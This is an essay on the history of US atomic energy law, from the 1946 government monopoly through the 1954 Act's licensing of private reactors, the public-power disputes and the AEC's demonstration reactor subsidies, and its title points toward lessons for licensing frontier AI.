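# From government atomic monopoly to licensed private reactors: the 1954 Atomic Energy Act and what it suggests for licensing frontier AI

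## The 1946 government monopoly and how the 1954 Act ended it

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress kept nuclear reactors, their fuel and most of the knowledge behind them under government control. The Act grew out of the wartime bomb program and was mainly concerned with weapons. Eight years later, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed private companies to own reactors, as long as each reactor had a federal license. The 1954 Act became the legal foundation of the American nuclear power industry. It is still in force, and the World Intellectual Property Organization's online copy, *Atomic Energy Act of 1954, United States of America*, includes amendments through July 2024.

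A nuclear power plant boils water to turn a turbine, as a coal plant does, but its heat comes from splitting atoms. When the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom absorbs a neutron, it can split, releasing heat and more than two neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. These neutrons move too fast to split other nuclei efficiently, so most reactors surround the fuel rods with a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Operators stop the reaction by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons. A coolant carries off the heat. In a light-water reactor, ordinary water is both moderator and coolant. *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker's 1984 history of early nuclear regulation, puts the heat from fully splitting one pound of uranium-235 at about ten million kilowatt-hours.

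Reactor fuel and bomb material overlap. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, which does not readily split, so the government built its first enrichment plants, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to concentrate the rarer uranium-235 for bombs. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, the other bomb material. The government built the wartime reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make it. An ordinary power reactor inevitably makes plutonium too, and a "breeder" reactor makes more fissionable material than it burns. The fragments of split atoms left in the fuel are also intensely radioactive and cause most of the danger to people nearby.

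### What the 1946 Act reserved to the state

President Harry Truman signed the 1946 Act on August 1, almost a year after Hiroshima. The delay came from a dispute over whether the military or civilians would control atomic energy. Atomic scientists protested the War Department's bill, which implied military control, and a Senate committee under Brien McMahon of Connecticut drafted the civilian version that passed. State ownership itself was widely accepted. Mazuzan and Walker point out that its champions included some of the most conservative members of Congress, who had fought big government throughout their careers.

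Congress made the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the exclusive owner of all facilities for producing fissionable material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The AEC also became the sole owner of the material itself, which included plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else it judged capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. Researchers and hospitals could borrow amounts too small for a weapon.

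Section 7 of the 1946 Act let the AEC license a civilian use of atomic energy once it judged the use to be of practical value. The AEC first had to report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects, and Congress then had ninety days to react. But the section barred licenses for any activity that produced fissionable material, except within the limits of the state-ownership rules. Reactors running on ordinary uranium make plutonium, which is fissionable, so this ruled out nearly any power plant a utility might have wanted to build.

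The Act also controlled information. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material, or on using that material to produce power, except what the AEC decided it could safely publish. Reactor engineering data was therefore secret until the AEC released it. Company staff needed an investigation by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) before they could see restricted data. Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States could bring the death penalty if a jury recommended it. The Act forbade exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed.

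The 1946 Act also barred new patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. The AEC had to open patents essential to civilian atomic energy to licensees for a royalty if the Act's policies required it.

Five commissioners, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, ran the AEC, and a general manager handled daily business. At the end of 1946 the agency took over the laboratories and factories of the Manhattan Project, the Army's bomb program, and kept the Army's practice of hiring outside organizations to run them. General Electric operated Hanford, Union Carbide the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and the University of California the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. So although the government owned everything, private firms had much of the working knowledge. By the time the government considered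 opening the field, some companies had a head start that others resented.

Congress oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five members from each chamber belonging to the same party. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to this committee, the only joint committee that could receive proposed legislation and recommend it to Congress. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed." Most of the AEC's work was secret until 1954, so few other members of Congress could check it.

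### How the monopoly loosened

In its first years, the AEC set electricity aside because uranium was scarce and bombs came first. The Soviet atomic test in August 1949 and Truman's decision the following January to pursue the hydrogen bomb made civilian reactors an even lower priority. Buck (1983), in *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, puts the cost of the expansion of weapons production that began in 1950 at three billion dollars over three years, among the largest peacetime federal construction projects ever.

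David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, had earlier headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, the big federal power producer. At the AEC, he gave industry limited access to atomic work. In 1947 he announced an advisory group of businessmen, led by the president of Detroit Edison, who could survey classified work for commercial possibilities. In 1949 the AEC let a second committee, under the utility executive Philip Sporn, examine reactor data. Lilienthal then resigned, and in June 1950 he called for the repeal of the 1946 Act in *Collier's*. "No Soviet industrial monopoly is more completely owned by the state," he wrote, than the industrial atom in America. His background in public power perhaps made this criticism harder to dismiss.

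That same summer his friend Charles Thomas, of the Monsanto Chemical Company, proposed to the AEC that Monsanto build and run reactors at its own expense. They would produce both electricity and plutonium, which the weapons program needed. Selling the plutonium to the government would offset the high cost of atomic electricity, which could not yet compete with power from coal. Detroit Edison and Dow Chemical submitted a similar proposal that fall.

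The AEC responded in January 1951 with the Industrial Participation Program, which was much more modest than what Monsanto wanted. Company engineers with security clearances could study existing reactor data and write a feasibility report. If a design looked promising, the AEC would consider paying for its development. Commonwealth Edison of Chicago joined at once, as did a team from Bechtel and Pacific Gas and Electric, and more companies joined in a second round in 1952. Most groups favored dual-purpose reactors but agreed on little else, and their designs used various combinations of graphite, heavy water, sodium and helium. The program showed that serious companies would assign engineers to reactor design even while the law forbade them to own the result. In December 1951, an AEC experimental breeder reactor in Idaho had also produced a token amount of electricity, which proved that a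 reactor could generate power.

Until 1952 the Joint Committee had focused mainly on military reactors. That year its staff compiled a four-hundred-page volume on atomic power and private enterprise, and in June 1953 the committee opened a month of public hearings. More than fifty people testified, representing forty-six companies, organizations and agencies. They agreed that atomic power mattered to the future economy, and most of them said that industry could not develop it without government help. Industry's spokesmen also complained about secrecy. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports their view that no industrial progress was possible until the restrictions on data eased.

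The hearings did not settle who would pay for what. AEC staff had drafted a plan for government development with private assistance, while advisers to the new president, Dwight Eisenhower, wanted private development with government assistance. Gordon Dean, the outgoing AEC chairman, told the committee that both should take part but did not say in what proportion. The National Security Council had already adopted a policy that March (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*). The Council expected the government to keep paying for long-term research. It also expected reactor owners to carry the financial risk, as in any normal business, and the states to take on increasing responsibility for safety, but both of these expectations turned out wrong.

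While the lawyers argued, the AEC found a way to build a power plant under the existing law. The administration had rejected a reactor for an aircraft carrier as too expensive. The AEC proposed to remove the naval features and finish the reactor as a power station, with Westinghouse as designer and Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran the Navy's submarine reactor project, in charge. Duquesne Light, a Pittsburgh utility, made an offer that the AEC described to the Joint Committee as almost too good to believe. The company would provide a site at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, supply the turbine and generator, contribute toward the reactor, operate the plant with its own crew and pay the AEC for the steam.

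The 1946 Act required the government to keep title to the reactor, so the Shippingport plant was part public and part private property. The reactor was a sixty-megawatt light-water design that kept its cooling water under pressure to prevent boiling and passed the heat to a second loop, where steam formed. Some people at the time questioned building a full-scale plant that had no chance of producing power at an economic cost, and private industry would not have paid for one. Shippingport nonetheless greatly improved the light-water reactor's commercial prospects. Engineers liked the type for its stability and because they knew how water behaves, but it was also further along than its rivals because of the work done for the submarine.

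On December 8, 1953, Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. He proposed an international agency that would collect fissionable material from the nuclear powers and allot it to peaceful uses. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August, and Eisenhower wanted to be frank about nuclear war while offering some hope. The proposal was partly propaganda, and he acknowledged in private that it would favor the United States, which had the larger stockpile. Mazuzan and Walker still credit him with a sincere wish to put the technology to better use, and he could have had both motives. Carrying out the proposal required a change in the law, because the 1946 Act prohibited this kind of cooperation. In February 1954, Eisenhower asked Congress to change the law for both foreign partners and private industry.

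### Why the hurry

American demand for nuclear electricity looked at least a generation away, so a slow program would have met it. In one of the more urgent forecasts, a presidential commission under William Paley suggested in 1952 that world shortages of fossil fuel might become serious as early as 1975.

Foreign competition made the matter urgent. Britain was making quick progress, but U.S. officials worried more that the Soviet Union would be first to offer atomic power to countries short of fuel. In October 1953, AEC commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that these countries might drift toward Moscow if the Soviets won. Dean told the Joint Committee that losing the lead would be a major setback to America's position in the world. Walker and Wellock conclude that the 1954 Act came partly from long-range energy needs but mostly from the wish to keep that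 lead, raise American prestige and show that atomic energy could do some good.

The two regulatory histories rely on what officials said in public while asking for new programs, when they had reason to stress Soviet competition. The histories are also not independent of each other, since Walker co-wrote both and the later one draws its early chapter from the first. But the Energy Department's historians, Holl and colleagues, find the same concerns inside the administration. They report that Eisenhower regarded American nuclear knowledge as a wasting asset because other nations would eventually acquire it on their own. They also cite an official who, addressing a presidential assistant, described the export of atomic technology as an "Atomic Marshall Plan." Prestige and rivalry therefore seem to have been the main motive.

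The fear of falling behind explains the timing of the 1954 Act better than it explains private ownership. Democrats in Congress shared that fear but concluded that the government should run a strong reactor program of its own. The Act's turn to private industry owed more to the outlook of a business-minded Republican administration. Eisenhower told Congress that private industry would bring the most progress at the least public cost. Companies also had their own reasons. Equipment makers saw customers in foreign countries that needed new sources of power immediately, and utilities wanted experience with a technology they might someday depend on.

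### What the 1954 Act changed and what it kept

The AEC sent the Joint Committee two draft bills in February 1954. W. Sterling Cole, the committee's chairman, refused to introduce them because he thought they gave the President almost unlimited authority, and the committee wrote a single bill of its own. Its counsel, George Norris Jr., needed a model for licensing private business and took the licensing provisions almost verbatim from the Communications Act of 1934, which governs radio stations. The model made sense because a broadcaster uses a public frequency for a fixed term under federal conditions without owning it, and a reactor owner would use government fuel in much the same way.

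The central change in the 1954 Act was to allow private ownership of reactors. The AEC remained the exclusive owner of production facilities except those it licensed, so a company could now own a reactor that made plutonium as a by-product. Before issuing a commercial license under section 103, the AEC had to find in writing that the type of reactor had practical value. Until then, a company could apply under section 104(b), which covered research and development leading toward proof of that value. For these licenses, the AEC had to limit regulation to the minimum that safety and security required.

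The license gave the owner limited rights. A commercial license lasted for a period the AEC set, up to forty years, and the AEC could renew it. It was never exclusive, and no company under foreign ownership or control could hold one. Before granting a commercial license, the AEC generally had to ask the Attorney General whether the license would create a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the AEC could suspend licenses, take back fuel or order plants into operation, with compensation for any damage.

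The 1954 Act changed the rules on information less than industry's relief might suggest. Its new definition of restricted data still covered the use of nuclear material to produce energy, so reactor data remained secret by default. Walker and Wellock therefore overstate the change when they write that the Act ended the government's monopoly on technical data. The Act did change the procedures for handling restricted data. The AEC now had to review its secrets continuously and release what it could publish without undue risk. The Civil Service Commission checked the people a licensee wanted to give access to restricted data, and the FBI stepped in where loyalty was in question. The President could also authorize exchanges of information on reactors and other civilian uses with countries that signed cooperation agreements, but never on how to design or build a weapon.

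Patents caused a longer fight. The Joint Committee's first bill would have dropped the special rules of 1946 with nothing to ease the transition. Lewis Strauss, who had become AEC chairman in 1953, objected, with Eisenhower behind him, that the few firms with AEC contracts would then lock up the industry. They asked for a period of compulsory licensing and got it, after a further argument between House and Senate. Under section 153, another company could ask the AEC for the right to use a patented invention. The AEC had to hold a hearing and find that:

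- the invention was of primary importance in atomic energy;
- a license to use it was of primary importance to the applicant's work;
- that work was of primary importance to the purposes of the Act;
- the applicant could not get reasonable terms from the patent's owner.

The owner then received a royalty but could not sue to stop the use. The rule covered patents whose owners had applied before September 1, 1959, which gave newcomers five years of protection. Inventions made under AEC contracts belonged to the AEC unless it waived its claim. Congress limited the outright ban on patents to inventions useful only in weapons.

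Under the 1954 Act, all "special nuclear material," the new legal name for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, remained federal property, and companies would pay to use it. The AEC had argued that it was impractical for the government to own the material inside reactors it did not own, and industry generally agreed. Alfred Iddles, president of the equipment maker Babcock & Wilcox, said continued federal title would put off investors. But the Joint Committee judged that Congress would never let private parties own enough material to make weapons, and it insisted on federal ownership. Each licensee also had to hold the government harmless for any damage the material caused, an early form of the liability problem that Congress took up again in 1957.

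The Act made one change to the AEC itself. The draft called the chairman its "principal officer," and Murray, who was on bad terms with Strauss, protested that this would produce a one-man commission. Strauss was already the President's special adviser on atomic energy and had access to information the other commissioners did not. The final text made the chairman "official spokesman" and gave all five members equal responsibility and authority. After a bitter Senate debate over public power, Congress passed the bill in August, and Eisenhower signed it on August 30. A week later he waved a "neutron wand" over a counter, sending a signal that started a bulldozer 1,200 miles away at Shippingport.

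Congress worked through the patent and title provisions line by line but said very little about safety. The 1954 Act refers repeatedly to protecting the health and safety of the public but does not specify how much protection is enough. Applicants had to be equipped to observe whatever safety standards the AEC might establish, and had to agree to observe them. Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of safety in the legislative history and little attempt to define the dangers. The House and Senate reports conceded that there had been little experience of the hazards of atomic plants in 1946, but stated that by 1954 it was evident that wider participation "need not bring with it attendant hazards" to the American people.

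Congress had a reasonable argument for leaving the details out of the 1954 Act. Reactor designs were multiplying, no commercial plant existed, and a standard set in the statute might have fitted none of the reactors that followed. Eisenhower had asked for flexibility, and legislators preferred to leave the specifics to engineers and other experts. Francis McCune of General Electric thought atomic energy would inevitably become one of the most heavily regulated American industries, and he asked mainly that the rules be clear. He also told the Joint Committee that accidents might happen no matter how careful people tried to be. The AEC already had to build weapons, and now it also had to encourage a private industry. It set up a staff to write the safety rules only after the Act had passed.

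## The dispute over public or private ownership of power reactors

The longest fight over the 1954 Act was about whether the government should produce and sell electricity, a question Americans had argued about for twenty years because of federal dams. In 1954, private, investor-owned utilities had about 65 percent of the country's generating capacity. Public power, meaning federal agencies, municipal systems and customer-owned cooperatives, had nearly 20 percent, up from four or five percent in 1932. The rest belonged to factories, mines and railroads that generated their own electricity. In *Public Power and Atomic Power Development*, Marks attributes public power's growth mainly to federal dams. He had been general counsel to both the AEC and the Bonneville Power Administration, which sold electricity from dams in the Northwest.

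Under Presidents Roosevelt and Truman, Congress nearly always attached a preference clause to new federal dams, giving public bodies and cooperatives first call on the power. The government either built lines to reach these customers or paid a private utility to carry (or "wheel") the power. Many towns went into the power business because this electricity was cheap. In the Tennessee Valley, a town that planned its own distribution system could leave the local private company with little choice but to sell out. Federal atomic electricity might have started the same process again.

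### The case for each side

Advocates of public power compared nuclear fuel to the falling water at federal dams, because the government owned both. Taxpayers had also paid for the research, so these advocates called atomic energy a national resource that Congress should not "give away."

Opponents of private ownership expected it to mean ownership by a few firms. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, reports that about 6,700 people worked directly for the AEC in 1952 and about 135,000 for its contractors, which shows how large a head start the contractors had. No public power agency joined the AEC's industrial reactor studies before late 1953. Marks leaves open whether this was because the agencies lacked enterprise or money, or because the AEC did not welcome them. The economist Walter Adams wrote that the new law "throttles competition and restricts opportunity," which Marks considered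 an extreme view.

Public-power advocates also doubted that private companies would build fast enough. Early reactors would lose money, and a company had to justify its losses to shareholders, while the government could build for national prestige. These groups at first asked Congress to put off any new law, saying that the technology and its social effects needed more study. They wanted to delay only private ownership, though, and urged vigorous federal development in the meantime.

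The Eisenhower administration and the private utilities expected competition to lower costs. Walker Cisler, president of Detroit Edison, told the Joint Committee that industry would use its own money to perform "its natural function of seeking out economic methods." The utilities also objected to the government selling electricity at all. They argued that federal power was cheap because appropriations and tax exemptions subsidized it. The administration explicitly opposed only new federal power projects and said that each community should choose between public and private supply.

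The argument from competition had a weakness: a private utility normally had a monopoly in its own territory, so its customers could not switch suppliers, whoever owned the reactor. Equipment makers could compete with one another, and uranium could compete with coal, but little competition was possible beyond that. The taxpayers' investment was a good reason to charge companies for what they received, or to open the patents to everyone, but a weaker reason for the government to run the plants.

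### The filibuster and the Dixon-Yates contract

In July 1954 the Joint Committee agreed unanimously on a bill that let private parties own reactors, although two of its Democrats, Chet Holifield and Melvin Price, filed separate views. After that, the public-power side mostly fought over the terms of private ownership, and its best opportunity came from a plan for a coal-fired power plant.

The AEC's factories in Tennessee and Kentucky used huge amounts of electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Under the proposed Dixon-Yates contract, named after two utility executives, the AEC would buy power from a private plant on the Mississippi River to offset power it would otherwise have bought from the TVA. The private power would supply the TVA's system near Memphis, not the AEC's own factories. Congressional Democrats suspected that the administration was using the AEC to undermine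 the TVA. The plan became public during the hearings on the atomic bill, and the two disputes merged. Democrats then held up the bill with a filibuster that Holl and colleagues rank among the longest in Senate history.

Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat on the Joint Committee, tried to block the contract by amending the bill. His amendment would have allowed the AEC to buy electricity only from suppliers who delivered it directly to AEC installations, and would have required it to submit every future contract to the Joint Committee. The Senate rejected the amendment on July 21 by 55 votes to 36 (Voteview roll-call database, *83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 189*). Section 164 of the final Act allowed contracts of the Dixon-Yates type but required the AEC to submit each one to the Joint Committee, as Anderson had wanted, and wait thirty days.

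The public-power side did better with the Johnson amendment, which authorized the AEC and other federal agencies to build commercial atomic plants. The Interior Department would have sold the power, with preference for public bodies. The Senate adopted the amendment and passed the bill on July 27, but House and Senate negotiators removed it. On August 13 the Senate voted down their first compromise, 48 to 41 (Voteview's *83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 242*). The chambers also still disagreed over patents and needed a second conference before the bill could go to Eisenhower.

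Democrats won control of Congress that November and attacked the contract again. They could not stop the AEC from signing it but threatened to nullify it the next year. Lyndon Johnson, their Senate leader, expected it to get "a quiet burial" (Time's *Broader Than Dixon-Yates*). Eisenhower canceled it in July 1955, after Memphis decided to build a city-owned plant instead.

### What the preference clauses were worth

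The 1954 Act barred the AEC from building plants to sell power commercially. The AEC could still build experimental reactors and production reactors, which made material for weapons, and sell any electricity they generated. Public bodies, cooperatives and regions with expensive power had preference both in buying this electricity and in getting commercial licenses from the AEC.

Marks doubted that the licensing preference would matter much. A similar rule for dams was valuable because good sites are scarce, and the rule could help a public applicant win a site that a private company also wanted. Reactors could go almost anywhere, and fuel looked likely to be plentiful, so a public agency would rarely need to displace a private applicant. The preference also did not apply to research licenses under section 104(b), which covered every plant then planned, including some as large as ordinary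 coal plants.

The preference in buying power also had little practical effect yet. Public and private utilities fought over the output of an AEC test reactor at West Milton, New York, although the output was small and too unreliable to serve ordinary customers. The AEC priced the power at 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, far below the cost of producing it. Marks thought the utilities wanted the prestige of selling atomic electricity, and that public agencies also wanted a precedent, especially for requiring the government to arrange delivery.

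The ban on commercial plants may have done public power little harm. Congress could still authorize federal plants by passing a new law, and even with the Johnson amendment in force, federal agencies would have needed appropriations and usually a further act. Marks concluded that the 1954 Act favored private power mainly by allowing it into the field, and that the preferences would help public agencies keep their existing position but not resume the growth of the 1930s. On the evidence, this seems right to me, except for one possibility that Marks raised.

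The AEC could build large reactors, call them production reactors, and sell the electricity as a by-product at a competitive price. Britain was already planning something similar. It assigned its plutonium an arbitrarily high value, which made the power look cheap.

### The bill for six government reactors

Albert Gore, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, introduced a bill in 1955 that directed the AEC to build six experimental power reactors in different parts of the country. The Gore-Holifield bill of spring 1956 again called for six plants but specified that they be large. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Civilian atomic power acceleration program* (1956) accompanied it to the Senate in June. Gore argued that losing the nuclear power race to the Soviet Union would be "catastrophic." Strauss, still the AEC chairman, suspected that the Democrats wanted an "atomic TVA" and fought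 the bill.

The bill passed the Senate but failed in the House by twelve votes. Holl and colleagues describe Strauss as jubilant and Anderson, who by then chaired the Joint Committee, as convinced that Strauss really opposed nuclear power. Democrats took the issue into that year's presidential campaign, attacking the administration for moving too slowly. In August 1957 the House showed its preference for working with industry by voting 214 to 135 to add $30 million for another round of the AEC's cooperative program (Voteview's *85th Congress > House > Vote 88*).

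The threat of government construction may have pushed private utilities to build, but the evidence is circumstantial. The companies were interested in reactors before Gore introduced his bills, and several had made proposals to the AEC by the summer of 1955, when his first bill was still in committee. But they had already seen in the 1954 fight what a Democratic Congress might do, and some had previously lost territory to public power. In the AEC's first round of demonstration projects, two private groups asked for almost no government help beyond insurance. They may have been trying to prove that federal plants were unnecessary, or they may just have wanted the AEC's approval, since it turned down applicants who asked for more.

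The effect on the AEC is a little easier to see. In September 1955 it offered to build and own the reactors in a second round of smaller plants, which suited public agencies short of money for experiments. Marks thought pressure from these agencies was beginning to influence the AEC. Holl and colleagues give another reason, the National Security Council's wish for small reactors that could compete in foreign markets. Both could have influenced the offer.

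Anderson also found other ways to get some of what the bill would have given him. In 1957, Clarence Cannon, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, complained that Congress had never specifically authorized the AEC's demonstration projects. Anderson proposed that the Joint Committee authorize them from then on, and the AEC reluctantly agreed. This gave the Democrats, who had failed to get government-built plants, a say over each project the AEC supported.

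John McCone succeeded Strauss in 1958 and tried to make peace. When he told the Joint Committee that the AEC had had a good program, Gore replied that it had "failed miserably." Gore now had a bill to spend $1 billion on nuclear development by 1965 (Time's *Reactor Reaction*). Time also reported that a panel of businessmen and engineers appointed by McCone had suggested that the government pay a major part of the costs. By then the two sides disagreed less about federal funding than about federal ownership.

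### Electricity from the Hanford N-reactor

The possibility that Marks had raised led to a dispute at Hanford, where the AEC was building a plutonium reactor called the N-reactor. Its designers had made it possible to add generators that would turn its waste heat into electricity. The ban on commercial plants did not apply, because the reactor's main purpose was to make plutonium. President Kennedy asked Congress for the generators in 1961.

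Bourke Hickenlooper, an Iowa Republican who had helped draft the 1954 Act, moved to delete the $95 million for the generating plant. The Senate defeated his amendment on July 18 by 54 votes to 36 (Voteview's *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 97*). Three weeks later the House voted 235 to 164 to instruct its negotiators to refuse the generators (Voteview's *87th Congress > House > Vote 70*). Democrats held the presidency and majorities in both chambers, but supporters of public power still could not get a federal atomic power station through the House.

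In 1962 Congress accepted a compromise. The Washington Public Power Supply System, an organization of local public utilities, would finance and own the generating plant and buy steam from the AEC. Private utilities could take half the electricity. Ownership was split much as it had been at Shippingport, except that a public body owned the generators. The compromise kept the federal government from selling the electricity and gave local public utilities a large new plant.

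### The small utilities' antitrust campaign

By the mid-1960s, private utilities were ordering reactors far too large for a small town to build or use alone. Many municipal systems and cooperatives bought their power wholesale from the same companies that wanted to take their customers. They feared that the companies would keep any savings from nuclear power, and they wanted to buy shares in the new plants or some of the electricity the plants produced.

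The antitrust review in the 1954 Act might have helped them, but it applied only to commercial licenses, which required the AEC to make a finding of practical value. The AEC declined to make that finding and kept licensing power reactors as research projects under section 104(b), even when utilities were buying them for ordinary service. Neither the antitrust review nor the preference for public applicants ever took effect.

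Municipal utilities challenged this practice in several licensing cases. Statesville and other North Carolina cities opposed Duke Power's application for its Oconee plant, arguing that the plant was plainly a commercial project. In 1969 a federal appeals court sided with the AEC, and the small utilities took their case to Congress.

In December 1970 Congress dropped the practical-value finding and put new commercial reactors under section 103. The Attorney General had to review applications to build them, and the AEC had to decide whether a license would create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws. If so, it could refuse the license or attach conditions. In later cases the conditions required utilities to offer smaller neighbors a share in a plant or to transmit power for them. This gave small utilities bargaining power over particular reactors, which the preference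 clause of 1954 had not. Congress ended the antitrust reviews for new applications in 2005.

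## Subsidies that drew utilities into building reactors

The 1954 Act let utilities own reactors, but few wanted one. A nuclear plant would cost far more than a coal plant to build and run, at least at first. Touran (2020), in *Nuclear Reactor Development History*, puts the capital cost of Shippingport at about ten times that of an equivalent fossil-fueled plant. An American Management Association symposium concluded in 1957 that the industry was unlikely to offer quick profits for a decade. Mazuzan and Walker read Strauss's 1954 remark that nuclear electricity could become "too cheap to meter" as a long-range hope, and believe he knew the heavy investment required was holding utilities back. A utility also lost little by waiting, since it could buy a better reactor after other companies had paid for the early mistakes.

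On January 10, 1955, the AEC announced the Power Demonstration Reactor Program to change this calculation. The AEC invited companies to propose reactors that they would design, build, own and operate, and it offered to pay for some of the research. Proposals were due by April 1.

### The terms of the first invitation

The AEC offered to waive its charge for using government fuel for up to seven years. It also offered to do agreed research in its national laboratories for free, pay for other research under fixed-sum contracts, and buy the plutonium the reactors made. The AEC would set its contribution when it approved a project, and the company would pay for any overrun, according to the AEC statement quoted in Davis (2014), *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace III*.

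The fixed sum left most of the economic risk with the company. Paying for research also entitled the AEC to share the results with everyone, which helped it answer accusations that it was favoring one firm. The 1954 Act barred the AEC from directly subsidizing private reactor construction, so research was the main thing it could pay for.

Holl and colleagues describe a "Shippingport dilemma" behind these terms. If the AEC gave a project a lot of help, the result would be another government reactor with some industrial participation, like Shippingport. If it gave little help, it would have little say over which reactors companies built, and it doubted that they would choose well or could bear the risk.

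A selection board of five members from the AEC's reactor development division, advised by engineers and physicists, judged each proposal on five points:

- how much it would contribute to making nuclear power competitive;
- what it would cost the AEC;
- how much financial risk the company would take;
- how competent and responsible the company was;
- what assurance the company gave that it would not abandon the project.

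These criteria conflicted. An untried design might produce the cheapest power in the long run, but it was the most likely to run over budget, and the companies best able to absorb an overrun had the least need for federal money. Four proposals arrived, and none strictly followed the criteria. Two amounted to government projects with some private help.

### How the terms changed

Commonwealth Edison of Chicago led a group that proposed a boiling-water reactor, a light-water type in which the cooling water boils in the core and the steam drives the turbine. Detroit Edison's group proposed the Fermi breeder reactor, later the subject of a Supreme Court case. The AEC approved both. It put off but later accepted the Yankee Atomic Electric Company's proposal for a pressurized-water plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, and the Consumers Public Power District's proposal for a sodium-cooled reactor at Hallam,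 Nebraska.

Consumers could not take on the financial risk of its plant, and other small utilities had the same difficulty. They and the Rural Electrification Administration, the federal agency that lent to electric cooperatives, complained that the program required too much capital and that its reactors were too big for small utilities. In September 1955 the AEC opened a second round for plants of five to forty megawatts. As at Shippingport, the AEC would pay for the reactor and own it, which also avoided the ban on construction subsidies.

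Six municipal or cooperative utilities and the University of Florida sent proposals under these terms, and the board found four worth negotiating. More than a year later the AEC had signed no agreements, because the utilities still feared the financial risk. The AEC then offered to hire the reactor manufacturer directly, leaving the utility to provide only the site and the conventional equipment. Two of the original proposals survived, for Elk River, Minnesota, and Piqua, Ohio. The AEC later added plants in Wisconsin and Puerto Rico on similar terms.

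The third round, announced in January 1957, was for private utilities willing to try advanced designs, and the AEC went back to roughly the terms of the first round. By the end of that summer, it was offering two very different deals at once. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Review of Proposals Under Power Demonstration Program* (1957) gives figures for one plant under each.

The AEC expected to spend $51.5 million on Hallam, which it had moved to second-round terms, compared with $16.6 million from Consumers. The AEC's share covered $18.2 million of research before construction, $24 million for the reactor, $8 million for fuel and unusual repairs afterward, and $1.3 million in waived fuel charges. Consumers was to contribute $5.2 million to the reactor itself, and the contract allowed that sum to change by no more than a quarter. The AEC also agreed to cover fuel costs above a set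 price per kilogram, but Consumers could still lose money if the fuel wore out early, because the plant would then need more.

Northern States Power, a private utility in Minneapolis, agreed to a $7 million cap on all AEC help for its Pathfinder plant. The company and ten other Midwestern utilities expected to pay nearly $23 million. The other ten would get training and technical information in return for their contribution to the research. The manufacturer, Allis-Chalmers, also carried part of the risk because it did much of its work at a fixed price.

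The AEC was therefore covering about three-quarters of Hallam's expected cost and less than a quarter of Pathfinder's. According to Touran, Strauss had said in 1955 that industry was willing to cover 90 percent of the cost of the program's plants, but industry's share fell short of that even for Pathfinder. The waived fuel charges, although prominent in the invitation, were a small part of the help in both cases.

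### What happened to the plants

The table lists the eleven demonstration plants from the three rounds, with dates and sizes from Holl and colleagues. "Start-up" means the first sustained chain reaction. Where a company owned the reactor, the AEC helped with research and waived fuel charges. A "superheat" reactor heats its steam a second time so the turbine can extract more energy from it.

| Plant and round | Reactor type | Megawatts | AEC help | Start-up | Fate |
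|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yankee, Mass. (1) | Pressurized light-water | 175 | Research, fuel | Aug. 1960 | Closed 1992 |
| Hallam, Neb. (1) | Sodium-cooled, graphite | 75 | Owned reactor | Aug. 1962 | Closed 1964 |
| Fermi, Mich. (1) | Sodium-cooled breeder | 61 | Research, fuel | Aug. 1963 | Partial meltdown 1966, decommissioned 1972 |
| Elk River, Minn. (2) | Boiling light-water | 22 | Owned reactor | Nov. 1962 | Closed 1968 |
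| Piqua, Ohio (2) | Organic-cooled | 11.4 | Owned reactor | June 1963 | Closed 1966 |
| BONUS, Puerto Rico (2) | Boiling light-water, superheat | 16.5 | Owned reactor | Apr. 1964 | Decommissioned 1968 |
| La Crosse, Wis. (2) | Boiling light-water | 50 | Owned reactor | July 1967 | Running in 1984 |
| Big Rock Point, Mich. (3) | Boiling light-water | 72 | Research, fuel | Sept. 1962 | Running in 1984 |
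| Parr, S.C. (3) | Heavy-water | 17 | Research, fuel | Mar. 1963 | Closed 1967 |
| Pathfinder, S.D. (3) | Boiling light-water, superheat | 58.5 | Research, fuel | Mar. 1964 | Closed 1967 |
| Peach Bottom, Pa. (3) | Gas-cooled | 40 | Research, fuel | Mar. 1966 | Closed 1974 |

Yankee was the program's best result. An argument over what research the AEC would do delayed the contract until June 1956, but construction then ran almost on schedule. Ten New England utilities paid the entire capital cost, which came out 23 percent below the estimate. They had good reason to watch the budget, since they would have had to pay for any overrun. They had also picked the same type of reactor as Shippingport's, and Westinghouse designed both.

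The plant ran for three decades. In 1992, after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised safety concerns, its owner decided that closing it would cost less than restarting it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale electricity prices, let the company recover all of its remaining investment in the plant, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision (Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Circuit Court OKs Abandoned Plant Cost Recovery* (1996)). So even at Yankee the owners did not carry all the risk, because a regulated utility can pass some of its losses on to customers.

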